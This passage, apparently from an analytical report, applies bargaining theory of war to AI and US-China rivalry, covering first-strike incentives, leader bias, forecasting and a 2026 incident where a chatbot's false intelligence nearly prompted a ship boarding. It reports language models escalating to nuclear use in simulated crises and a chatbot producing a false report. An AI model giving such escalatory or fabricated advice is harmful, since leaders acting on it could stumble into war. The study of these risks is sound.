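Saving on future arms spending is a weak reason for war between the United States and China. A war would save money only if it ended the need to arm, and neither side could expect to disarm a nuclear power. Much spending on AI also has civilian benefits. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites the analyst Paul Scharre, who finds that military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than spending does in a true arms race. It adds that arms races do not reliably lead to war.

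### When no deal survives

So far A's chance of winning has been the same whoever attacks. Now let g be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and h its chance if B does. A has no reason to attack as long as its share, x, is larger than g − a. B has no reason to attack as long as x is smaller than h + b. A peaceful settlement has to meet both conditions:

g − a < x < h + b

Such a settlement exists only if

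g − h < a + b

If striking first instead of being struck raises A's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war, no deal will hold. Fearon shows that this is a commitment problem, because under any division at least one state would do better by attacking.

Suppose A would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first and 0.55 if B did, so striking first raises either side's chance of winning by 0.10. With the old costs, any share for A between 0.55 and 0.70 is stable. With the new costs of 0.02 for A and 0.03 for B, no share is stable, because A will attack if it gets less than 0.63 and B will attack if A gets more than 0.58.

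| Gain from striking first | Stable shares for A if war costs 0.25 | Stable shares for A if war costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 to 0.70 | None |
| 0.30 | None | None |

Suppose peace gives A a share of 0.60 and B 0.40, the gain from striking first is 0.10, and war causes only small losses. A would expect 0.63 from striking first, and B would expect 0.42, so each is tempted. If both attack at once, A expects 0.58 and B 0.37, so both are worse off than at peace. The threat of retaliation in a later dispute may not deter either side, because the victim of a successful first strike may not survive to retaliate.

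Fearon warns that an "offensive advantage" can mean three different things. If attacking is merely cheaper than defending, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war narrows but does not disappear. If a technology makes total victory and total defeat both more likely, cautious states may become less willing to fight. If it gives the attacker better odds of winning, it can remove every stable deal, which the other two cannot do. A drone that just makes attacks cheaper is therefore less dangerous than a cyberattack that works only against an unprepared enemy.

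Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself, partly because of the events of July 1914. Europe's leaders had the same weapons in June, when they were at peace. They began to worry about striking first only late in the crisis, and they also saw political disadvantages in doing so. A first-strike advantage probably does more harm when a dispute is already hard to settle, by narrowing the range of settlements both sides would accept.

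### Does AI favour the side that strikes first?

AI could increase the gain from a surprise attack by helping the attacker find targets and hit them before the defender can react. In the Iran war, CSIS reports that Iranian missile and drone attacks fell by 80 to 90 per cent after about the first five days of intense fighting. CSIS does not say how much AI contributed, and the United States was far stronger than Iran, so the case shows only how much an early assault can achieve against a much weaker enemy.

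Command systems are an especially tempting target, because disrupting them could stop an enemy from using forces that are still intact. An attacker that has secretly entered one also has a reason to act soon, since the defender may find and repair the flaw it used at any time. If AI helped the defender find flaws faster, the attacker would have less time to act. But *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that current AI-run attacks tend to be fairly easy to detect, which makes surprise harder.

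The same tools help defenders, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI may shift the balance between attack and defence in unpredictable ways. In cyberspace, that balance depends heavily on whether defenders act on what they learn. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) expects AI to produce many reports of possible flaws, while the capacity to check them and decide what to fix stays scarce. It recommends decoy systems that waste the attacker's time and money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests will have the advantage over a defender who does not. A well-funded military network should be harder to attack by surprise than a neglected power company, but an enemy could choose either target.

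Recent evidence suggests that defenders have the advantage on land. In the first half of 2026 Russia lost nearly eight soldiers for every Ukrainian soldier lost, compared with two or three for much of the war. NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* (2026) quotes CSIS as attributing this largely to Ukraine's drones, some of them AI-enabled. If each side is more likely to win by defending than by attacking, the stable range widens. Suppose A would win with probability 0.57 by attacking and 0.63 by defending. Even with the new low costs, any share for A between 0.55 and 0.66 is stable, so the range is 0.11 wide instead of 0.05.

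Defence against drones is also becoming cheaper. A Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, while a Patriot missile costs more than $3 million, according to Just Security. Ukraine fired about 700 advanced Patriot missiles in four winter months, more than the roughly 600 that their manufacturer produced in a year. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* finds that Russia has often lost more than three-quarters of its drones and kept sending them to wear down Ukraine's defences. Modern War Institute points out that air defences also keep enemy bombers away, a benefit that price comparisons leave out. War on the Rocks notes that a state is less likely to attempt a surprise attack if surveillance drones near the border would reveal its preparations.

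A war over Taiwan would be fought largely at sea and in the air, so the war in Ukraine is a poor guide to it. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes how militaries hope to destroy aircraft carriers and other expensive systems with cheap AI-guided drones. An enemy has more to gain from striking first against a force that depends on a few carriers and large bases. Iran's attacks damaged at least 228 structures on American bases, but CSIS finds little evidence that they seriously restricted operations. The United States had already evacuated many people, and a surprise attack might not have left time for that. Replacing a few large targets with thousands of scattered drones would leave less for a first strike to destroy. But it could also make fighting cheaper, so peace would become more secure only if the gain from striking first fell by more than the combined costs of war.

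## Leaders, domestic politics and error

The bargaining model treats each state as a single person who calculates correctly and cares about the whole country. Real presidents and party leaders misjudge their odds, want to stay in office and depend on supporters who may profit from a war. Fearon deliberately left these factors out, but his critics think they may cause more wars than the ones he included. Some of these factors only change the model's inputs, such as each side's estimate of its chances, while others can block a deal that both countries should want.

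### Overconfidence, losses and honest disagreement

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues asked volunteers to predict how well they would do in a simulated conflict, then had them play it as national leaders. The players were overconfident on the whole, and the most overconfident were more likely to attack.

A rationalist can include overconfidence in the bargaining model. Suppose A would really win with probability 0.6, and each side overestimates its own chance by 0.10. Their estimates of A's chance then differ by 0.20. The states can still settle if war would cost them a total of 0.25 of the value at stake, but not if it would cost 0.05. Overconfidence therefore leads to war only when the costs of fighting are low enough or something else prevents a settlement. But a rationalist who argues this way accepts that the mistake itself comes from psychology,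 so sharing secrets would not necessarily correct it.

People also take risks to avoid losses that they would not take for gains. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble has a larger expected loss, 3,200, but 92 per cent chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80 per cent took the certain 3,000.

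A declining state may see its position in the same way. Conceding to its rival is a certain loss, while war offers some chance of losing nothing. Preferring war for this reason would break Fearon's assumption that leaders do not love risk. But the preference must also be strong enough to outweigh the destruction war causes. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects accepted a gamble with an expected loss about 7 per cent larger than the certain loss they could have taken instead. If B faced a certain loss of 0.30, the extra expected loss would be about 0.02, which is less than the 0.15 that B loses from war's destruction in the original example. Some subjects might have accepted a worse gamble, but this choice does not show whether they would.

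Loss aversion can also restrain a state, because an attack risks what it already has. When a declining state does attack, it is hard to tell whether psychology was responsible, since a calm government might have attacked for the reasons Fearon gives.

Jonathan Kirshner makes a more basic objection in *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000). Fearon holds that two rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate of how a war would go. Kirshner replies that experts with the same information disagree all the time, and that war is too complex for there to be one correct reading of the evidence. Brundage and Kreps's very different forecasts of AGI are an example of such disagreement, although the two also defined AGI differently.

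Fearon attributes such disagreements to bounded rationality. When a problem is too hard to solve, people fall back on rules of thumb, and their rules differ. He accepts that this may cause wars but does not count it as a rationalist explanation. Whatever the label, the remedy depends on why the governments disagree. Inspections or better spying could help if one of them has a secret. More facts may not resolve a disagreement over how to interpret the same facts, as with the different starting beliefs that Fey and Ramsay allow for.

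### Leaders who gain more than their country

Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli's *Political Bias and War* (2007) examines what happens when the leader who decides on war would get a different share of the country's gains than of its losses. It defines the leader's bias as the share of gains divided by the share of losses, so an unbiased leader has a bias of 1. If a dictator's family would get 3 per cent of any captured oil revenue but owns only 2 per cent of the wealth that war puts at risk, the dictator's bias is 1.5.

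Jackson and Morelli find that some payment from one country to the other will always prevent war if both leaders are unbiased and agreements are binding. If either leader is biased enough, there may be no such payment.

Their reasoning can be adapted to the original example. Let β be the bias of A's leader. The leader values whatever A wins in a war β times as highly as the same amount gained peacefully, so war is worth βp − a. B will concede at most p + b. No deal is possible when

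βp − a > p + b

which rearranges to

β > 1 + (a + b) / p

With p at 0.6 and a total cost of 0.25, the limit is about 1.42. The dictator with a bias of 1.5 values war at 0.80 and so fights rather than accept the 0.75 that B would have conceded, even though A as a country expects only 0.50 from war. If AI cut the total cost of war to 0.05, a bias of about 1.08 would be enough to lead to war.

The dictator fights because a peaceful concession would bring the family only its usual 2 per cent. If B could arrange for the family to get 3 per cent of the concession as well, the dictator would accept any share above about 0.53. A rationalist can therefore say that domestic politics makes deals harder to design but not impossible. But a government can rarely give another country's leader the popularity that follows a victory, and it may not want to be seen bribing a dictator.

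A leader who bears none of the losses from war but gains nothing extra from victory is less dangerous. If A had such a leader, A would accept no less than 0.60, instead of 0.50, and B would still concede up to 0.75. If neither leader bears any losses, the range of settlements both would accept shrinks to 0.60 alone, and even slight bias or overconfidence can cause war.

Bias can even help a country. With a bias of 1.3, A's leader would refuse anything below 0.68, so B has to offer more than it would to an unbiased leader. Jackson and Morelli find that when payments are possible, at least one country will choose a biased leader for this reason. This choice could be disastrous if the rival misjudged how biased the leader was.

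### Staying in office

Staying in office can matter to a leader as much as money. Suppose A's leader values staying in office at 0.5 and will keep office if A wins a war, but lose it after a settlement or a defeat. War is then worth 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 to the leader, and again B cannot offer enough. If the leader would instead lose office only after a defeat, they would accept a share as low as 0.30 to avoid that risk, even though the country's own minimum is 0.50.

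Fear of losing office can push a leader towards war or away from it. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans find that the effect depends on how the leader might be removed. Leaders in danger of a coup or revolt are more likely to start conflicts, while those who can expect to leave safely have less reason to risk one.

Leaders also differ in how far ahead they look. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) quotes the political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy, who think democratic leaders tend to have short time horizons and so are less inclined to fight now over a future threat. In the earlier example, a yearly fall of 0.04 was enough to make B attack. If B's leader cares about only the next three years, it takes a yearly fall of about 0.13.

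A leader who will soon leave office has less reason to fight a war to prevent a later decline, so short horizons in the declining state favor peace. In the rising state they can lead to war, because a leader who will soon retire has little reason to make large concessions today for gains that a successor will enjoy. American presidents face a term limit and Xi Jinping does not, so Xi would have more reason to attack if China were declining than a president would if the United States were. The difference may be small in practice, because a president can care about what happens to the country, the party or their own reputation after leaving office.

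### Who would profit from a conflict over AI

AI companies benefit from competition short of war because governments that fear falling behind buy more of their products, may relax rules that slow the companies down, and may keep foreign rivals out of the market. Defence officials also get larger budgets, and politicians get an enemy to campaign against.

War would be much worse for most of these companies. The most advanced AI chips come largely from factories in Taiwan, which a war between the United States and China could destroy or cut off. Data centres would be targets, as Amazon's were in the Gulf. Arms makers and firms that sell software to the military might still profit, but a company that earns most of its money from ordinary customers would probably lose.

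Many firms have a reason to encourage an AI race and a reason to oppose the war it might lead to. Even if no company wants war, lobbying can bring two rival states closer to the conditions for preventive war if it speeds up a power shift or persuades each government that the other is about to gain a decisive lead. The companies would profit from every year of tension but bear only part of the losses from a war.

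### Testing the commitment problem in the laboratory

Historical data mix psychology, politics and strategy. In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition at a time and pay participants according to how well they play.

Tingley turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game. One player proposes how to divide a prize. If the other accepts, there is a known probability that they play another round. If the other refuses, they fight, which means both pay a cost and a lottery gives the whole prize to one of them. The proposer's odds in the lottery improve after the first round, so the other player may want to fight in the first round.

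Tingley varied the chance of another round. In most experiments on cooperation, a longer future helps because players who cheat can expect retaliation. Under Fearon's model, a longer future should make fighting more likely here. In an example that ignores the cost of fighting, the proposer's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.7. If the chance of another round is 50 per cent each time, players can expect one more round on average, and the proposer can offer enough to prevent a fight. If the chance is 90 per cent, they can expect nine more, and the weakening player should fight at once.

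Costly fights became more likely as the chance of the game continuing rose, which matches the model's prediction, at least in direction. Spite or a sense of fairness would not easily explain why people refuse low offers more often when the game is likely to last longer, though either might explain why some people refuse them at all.

In the model, a player always fights or never does, depending on which side of the limit the numbers fall. Tingley's subjects only tended to follow this pattern, and the tendency was clearest after they had gained experience of the game. No leader gets to practise preventive war between great powers, so the early rounds may be the better guide to what a government would do.

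Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, compared the effects of the commitment problem and private information. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was already shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. Quek tested private information only where players already had a strong reason to fight, so it may still cause conflict in other settings. The results suggest that understanding each other would not be enough to keep two governments at peace during a large shift in power.

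Quek also checked the result against Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Japanese leaders knew the United States was much stronger in the long run. But the American oil embargo was draining Japan's reserves while the United States built more ships, so Japan's chances would worsen if it waited.

In a later experiment, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated wars of this kind, provided that the side about to become stronger began by making a large enough offer. But the players in all these experiments were competing for small payments and had no voters, generals or nuclear weapons to consider. The results are therefore good evidence that people can understand the incentive to fight early, but not of how often states would act on it.

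### What leaders believe about AGI

A power shift can cause a preventive war only if the declining state expects it. In the fast case described earlier, B could attack if it put the chance of the shift coming within a year at little more than 10 per cent. A government that put the chance at 2 per cent would not attack, even if the true figure were 40 per cent.

The Trump administration's National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future", according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve leadership in AI. Neither phrase shows that leaders expect AGI soon, or that they expect it to disarm a rival. A government that expects AI to transform industry and armies over 20 years could use the same words, which also help to justify spending.

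An article in AI Frontiers argues that policymakers treat AI competition as all or nothing. Germany launched only 59 per cent as many capital ships as Britain between 1908 and 1912 and still had a fleet that Britain had to take seriously. China deters the United States with about 16 per cent as many nuclear warheads. Few leaders today would be content with either percentage of a rival's AI capability.

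Delaney and Mazarr describe influential Chinese views in which AI advances more gradually and superintelligence is more doubtful. Xi's own beliefs are much less clear. If he shares these views, they weaken the motive for a preventive attack, and the deals available to the two countries resemble those in the slow case.

Peace that depends on disbelief could end quickly, because one startling demonstration might raise Chinese leaders' estimate from 2 per cent to 30 per cent within weeks, when little time was left to negotiate. Leaders can also overestimate the advantage of attacking. AI Frontiers points out that before 1914 many thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, but the war showed that they favoured the defender. It describes a similar belief today, that AI rewards whoever strikes first. If both governments believed this strongly enough, whether or not it was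 true, no settlement would look safe to them.

### Advice from machines

Leaders may increasingly ask AI systems what to do in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used nuclear weapons. Most of this nuclear use was on the battlefield, and all-out attacks on cities were rare.

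Some of the findings fit poorly with bargaining theory. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides' threats were highly credible. In the standard model, a credible threat should help the two sides reach a deal. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Two leaders who followed advice from such models could miss a settlement that both preferred to war.

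The rules of the game pushed the results towards escalation. Once a game had reached the nuclear level, each action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made it one to three steps more severe. Only the side that suffered the accident knew it was unintended. Payne wanted to see whether the models could explain their own accidents and recognise their opponent's. No accident made an action milder, as can happen in reality when an order goes astray or a weapon fails to fire.

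There were 46 accidents, and 86 per cent of the games had at least one. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, but an accident escalated it to all-out war and ended the game before anyone could explain. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one game out of 21. It is therefore misleading to treat GPT-5.2's two all-out wars and Claude's none as a comparison of the models' choices.

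The 95 per cent figure is also the share of games with at least one nuclear strike, and a long game gives many chances for one. Even the most aggressive model chose nuclear strikes in at most 11 per cent of its actions, including accidents. A single strike would be disastrous in a real crisis, but the low share of actions makes the headline figure less alarming.

The models played each other, so the games do not show whether people would have been more careful. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups largely agreed but also differed significantly, and the researchers advised caution in following a model's strategic recommendations. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, and a model's behaviour can change a great deal between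 versions.

AI Frontiers doubts that any leader would let a machine decide on nuclear war. American law calls for keeping a human in the loop, and Chinese rules reserve the decision for the chairman of the Central Military Commission. Political leaders are also usually confident in their own judgement. AI could still influence them through the intelligence reports they receive.

### The Chinese ship

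Something like this happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An American intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the armed forces prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ten days later, in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) drew wider conclusions from CNN's account.

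An analyst asked a chatbot about data connected with a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The chatbot combined classified and public information and wrongly answered that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst missed the mistake, used AI again to format the report and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials looked at the report more closely and stopped the operation.

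The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst at a special operations command discovered that AI had produced the report. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

The story rests on four anonymous sources. US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

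Boarding the ship would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic dispute, as The Maritime Executive says, but one source's claim to CNN that the report "almost started a war" goes further than the known facts. War would have required China to respond with force and both governments to keep escalating. Both would have had strong reasons to stop, and the boarding party would soon have found that the cargo was not what the report claimed.

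The episode was an error rather than a failure of bargaining. Neither government was holding out for better terms, and no coming shift in power made the United States want to act. But bargaining theory helps explain why asking Beijing might not have corrected the mistake. China would have denied that the ship carried nuclear parts whether or not it did, so American officials would have had little reason to believe the denial.

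Even a perfectly rational government can act on false evidence, but it should allow for how often its sources are wrong. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear parts, and a chatbot flags every such ship but also wrongly flags one innocent ship in 1,000. It will flag about ten innocent ships for every guilty one, so a flagged ship has only about a 9 per cent chance of being guilty. According to The Maritime Executive, the analyst's report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. CNN's sources described similar earlier errors and said the armed forces had no common rules for catching AI mistakes when they choose targets.

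## Whether AI forecasting and intelligence could remove uncertainty

The intelligence report on the Chinese ship gave American commanders a false belief. More reliable AI might instead correct governments' mistakes about each other, and so prevent some wars. The hopeful argument has four steps:

1. AI estimates each side's strength and resolve better than people can.
2. The two governments arrive at similar estimates.
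3. Each knows that the other has them.
4. Both can then see which settlements they prefer to war, and they agree on one.

AI could make a settlement possible without making the two sides' estimates match exactly. In the example of mutual optimism, A put its chance of winning at 0.7, B put A's chance at 0.4, and war would have cost 0.25 in total. The two could settle if AI brought their estimates just over 0.05 closer together. If AI also lowered the total cost of war to 0.05, it would have to remove more than five-sixths of the 0.3 gap between the estimates.

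The estimates also would not have to be right. If both governments think A would win with probability 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5, they can still settle, though on terms too generous to A.

### Kreps's shared simulations

In a volume with colleagues, Kreps imagines AGI as a forecasting tool that leaders would consult before acting. It could estimate the economic damage from sanctions, the effect of a blockade on domestic politics, or the chance that a proxy conflict would spread. Kreps thinks governments with similar forecasts would have a common starting point for diplomacy, so the uniformity that people often criticize in AI's effect on writing and art would be an advantage here.

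Under Kreps's proposal, governments and companies would build their own simulators and agree on common rules for the assumptions, the stress tests and the format of the results. She considers a single system under the United Nations unrealistic. Joining would be voluntary, and no state would give up control of its system. Kreps assumes only moderate transparency, in which governments would see each other's test results and computing power, but not necessarily designs or data.

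Two governments could use the same rules and still get different results, because each would enter its own secret figures. A state with a reason to bluff in negotiations would also have a reason to enter false figures in a shared simulation.

The results also depend on what each side is assumed to want. War on the Rocks describes crises simulated with language models, in which both sides found ways to avoid escalation until the researchers told one of them to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. A simulator shared by two governments would need correct assumptions about each side's aims, but those aims are often what the governments are unsure about.

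Kreps acknowledges that shared systems could spread mistaken assumptions if governments treated the results as neutral truth. Two sides that share a wrong estimate of A's chance of winning can still make a deal, but they will see less reason to make one if both underestimate the risk of nuclear escalation.

### AI against the best human forecasters

AI now answers ordinary forecasting questions about as well as the best people do. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October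 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and that many of the questions were unlike the new geopolitical problems that governments face. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result.

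The forecasting site Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same new questions, so the comparison doesn't rely on old human forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best AI systems trailed a team of professional forecasters by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 1.25 points in the spring of 2026 and a statistically insignificant 0.26 in the summer. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September, an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

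A government deciding what to demand needs conditional forecasts, such as whether it would win if it attacked and whether its rival would fight if it asked for a little more. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions when researchers tested it around late 2025. The experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on them.

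Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose large demands have usually succeeded, but mostly because the states that made them already knew their opponents were weak. A government without that knowledge could not expect the same success. Researchers are using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study how well AI separates causation from correlation. They can replay the game with a single change, which is impossible with a real crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

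In a crisis, forecasts must also change quickly as news arrives. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites 2025 research that found language models usually revised their forecasts too little, and did so inconsistently.

### New wars and continuing wars

A conflict-prediction system can look accurate without predicting any new wars. Suppose 40 of 200 countries are at war this year. Next year 38 of those wars continue, two end, and two begin elsewhere. A rule that predicts no change is right about 196 of the 200 countries and identifies 95 per cent of next year's wars, but it misses both new ones, which are the kind that rivals still at peace need warning of.

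*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares two language models with simpler statistical methods on 660 cases from conflict zones. One of these methods used only eleven numbers from a recent period, without identifying the country, and produced more useful forecasts than either language model. In the most neglected conflict zones, one of the language models predicted "yes" in every case. That model has 70 billion parameters and is far weaker than the best forecasting systems of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what those systems could do.

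The success of the simpler method suggests that recent events carry much of the useful information. They help less when there has been no recent fighting, as between the United States and China. Wars between great powers are also too rare for anyone to build a record of predicting them.

Testing AI on past wars does not solve this problem, because a model's training data may include how they ended. Telling the model to ignore that information does not reliably work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to ignore information from their training had Brier scores 52 per cent different from those of models trained without it.

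### What no forecaster can know

Fearon argues that some things would remain unpredictable even to a superintelligence. A general could choose between several plans of attack by tossing a coin in private, and no AI could predict the choice before the order went out. Other events depend on too many unobservable interactions to be predictable. Fearon thinks AI could not predict with certainty whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, just as it could not predict months ahead whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day.

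These limits need not prevent a settlement, because the two sides only have to agree on the odds, not on who would win. Suppose A can land on either of two beaches and B can defend only one. A wins with probability 0.8 if B defends the wrong beach and 0.4 if B defends the right one. If A chooses by tossing a coin, neither side can know who would win, but both can calculate that A's chance is 0.6 and bargain from there.

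Fearon's point about missing test data is harder to answer. If one AI system gives A a 70 per cent chance of winning and another gives it 50 per cent, it could take dozens of similar wars to show which was better calibrated. A good record of forecasting elections and interest rates is only weak evidence that a system can forecast wars involving weapons that nobody has used.

Leaders may therefore give an AI forecast no more weight than other advice. In a crisis exercise described by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), participants wanted to know the reasons for the AI's recommendations and weighed those recommendations against the views of the human experts in the room. If leaders in Washington and Beijing did the same, similar AI forecasts could still lead them to different decisions.

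### War in the error term

Some wars may be hard to predict because people use predictions to avoid them. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that states adjust their demands to what they know. If A knows B has a strong army, A asks for less, so B's known strength changes the terms of the deal without causing a war. The remaining causes of war are mistakes that neither side could have foreseen. These belong to what statisticians call the error term, the part of an outcome that known factors do not explain.

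Gartzke compares a state to an archer who allows for the wind but still cannot put every arrow in the same place. He expects researchers to become better at predicting crises, but to do little better than chance at predicting which crises will become wars. If a state learned from an AI forecast that its demand would lead to war, it would probably reduce the demand and avoid the war.

Gartzke accepts that war becomes less likely as uncertainty shrinks, so AI forecasts could still be useful. But his argument suggests that any remaining wars would be hard to foresee, and that a record of predicting past wars would be a poor measure of how much the forecasts helped.

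*Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke, 2003) corrected a mistake in the original proof. The 1999 example treats war and peace as equally likely, but the risk can vary in a predictable way. In that example, two states, A and B, dispute $100 and are equally likely to win a war over it. War would cost A $20. Only B knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $50. A's best demand then brings a 30 per cent chance of war. If war would cost A $40 instead, the chance falls to 10 per cent. An outsider could therefore tell which dispute was more dangerous without knowing whether either would end in war.

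Gartzke's argument also fits preventive wars less well, because both sides may see one coming. He replies that if states can foresee how such a war would end, they could agree to the same terms at the start. But the ending may depend on the fighting. If B's attack would destroy A's weapons programme, A's promise to abandon it would be worth less to B, since A could restart the programme in secret.

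### Strength, resolve and deception

AI has more evidence about a state's strength than about its resolve. It can combine satellite images, intercepted messages and factory output to estimate how many missiles a state has. It is harder to infer how many deaths a leader would accept to keep an island, and the leader may not know until the crisis comes. Better estimates of strength would still be valuable, because uncertainty about strength makes peace harder to secure than uncertainty about the cost of war does.

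AI could also act as a mediator, but the governments would still have reasons to mislead it. *Uncertainty and incentives in crisis bargaining* shows that, under fairly weak conditions, no bargaining procedure based on voluntary agreement can reduce the chance of war to zero. This limit would apply to even a very intelligent mediator unless it could find out the facts without relying on what the two governments told it.

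A state can also deceive the AI that watches it. In the example of the hidden AI system, A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong. Suppose A's analysts look for a pattern of military exercises that 90 per cent of strong states show but only 10 per cent of weak ones do. A demands 0.4 if it sees the pattern and 0.7 if it does not. War then happens only if B is strong but does not show the pattern, and the chance of that is 5 per cent.

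If weak states learn to imitate the pattern and half of them show it, A can still rely on it. The chance of war stays at 5 per cent, although A now makes the smaller demand of many weak states. If 80 per cent of weak states show the pattern, a B that shows it is 47 per cent likely to be weak. This is above the 40 per cent threshold at which A risks war by demanding 0.7, so A goes back to making that demand whatever it sees. Even an AI that reads the exercises perfectly then doesn't help A, and the chance of war rises to 50 per cent.

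Other kinds of deception could target the forecasts themselves. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices researchers had shown it. If a government's forecasting system relied that heavily on market prices, a rival might be able to change the forecasts by placing bets. Carnegie warns that deepfake videos could also confuse leaders about an enemy's intentions. It expects the resulting doubts to slow decisions, which could help in a crisis unless one side thought it had to strike first.

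### When only one side has the forecast

Better information can cause a war that would not have happened if both sides had stayed ignorant. Suppose neither A nor B knows whether B is weak or strong, because nobody has tested B's new AI weapons. A would win with probability 0.6 if B is weak and 0.3 if B is strong. Both sides think the two cases are equally likely, so they agree that A's chance of winning is 0.45. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, so B expects 0.45 from fighting and accepts A's demand for 0.55, which avoids war.

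Suppose B gets an AI system that correctly predicts how B's weapons would perform, and A knows that B has the system but cannot see its predictions. As in the example of the hidden AI system, A gambles on 0.7, and there is war whenever B is strong.

| Who knows how B's weapons would perform | A demands | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.55 | None |
| Only B | 0.70 | 50 per cent |
| Both sides, and each knows the other knows | 0.70 if B is weak, 0.40 if B is strong | None |

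B's expected payoff is 0.45 with or without its forecast, while the forecast lowers A's from 0.55 to 0.45. If A did not know about the forecast, it would keep demanding 0.55. A strong B would refuse, so the chance of war would again be 50 per cent.

Giving both sides the forecast may not prevent war if one of them does not know that the other has it. Suppose B is weak and A has secretly found this out. B thinks it can still bluff, so it publicly vows to keep 0.6, as a strong state would. That leaves A with 0.4, but A expects 0.5 from war. If B cannot back down from its vow, A attacks. B would not have made the vow if it had known that A knew it was weak.

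A could warn B, but to be believed it might have to reveal how it found out, and B could then close off that source. A shared simulation could help because each side would see the other receive the same result, but only if both trusted its inputs.

### When a correct forecast causes war

A forecast that both governments share and believe can still lead to war if it predicts a shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* favours more openness about AI capabilities, but warns that learning about a rival's progress could make a country more worried and more likely to fight.

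In the earlier example, a breakthrough by A would cut B's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3, and B attacked if it put the chance of a breakthrough in the coming year above about 13 per cent. Suppose the chance is 10 per cent. Without a better forecast, B waits. If B can forecast perfectly whether the breakthrough will come, it attacks in the one case in ten where it will, so the chance of war rises from zero to 10 per cent.

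If B had started with an estimate of 20 per cent, it would have attacked even without the forecast. A perfect forecast would cut the chance of war from 100 per cent to 20 per cent, because in four cases out of five B would learn that it had nothing to fear that year. Better forecasting is therefore most dangerous when B's vague fears are not strong enough to make it attack.

Earlier warning does not solve the problem either, because B can accept concessions for years and still attack just before the breakthrough. The extra time helps only if the two states use it to make the shift in power smaller or slower.

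AI progress is also one of the subjects that forecasters predict worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI tests. The experts improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating it. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so within months.

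If governments make the same mistake, a declining state may underestimate the coming shift in power and see no reason to attack until a surprise makes it sharply raise its estimate.

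## Whether AI agreements could be verified

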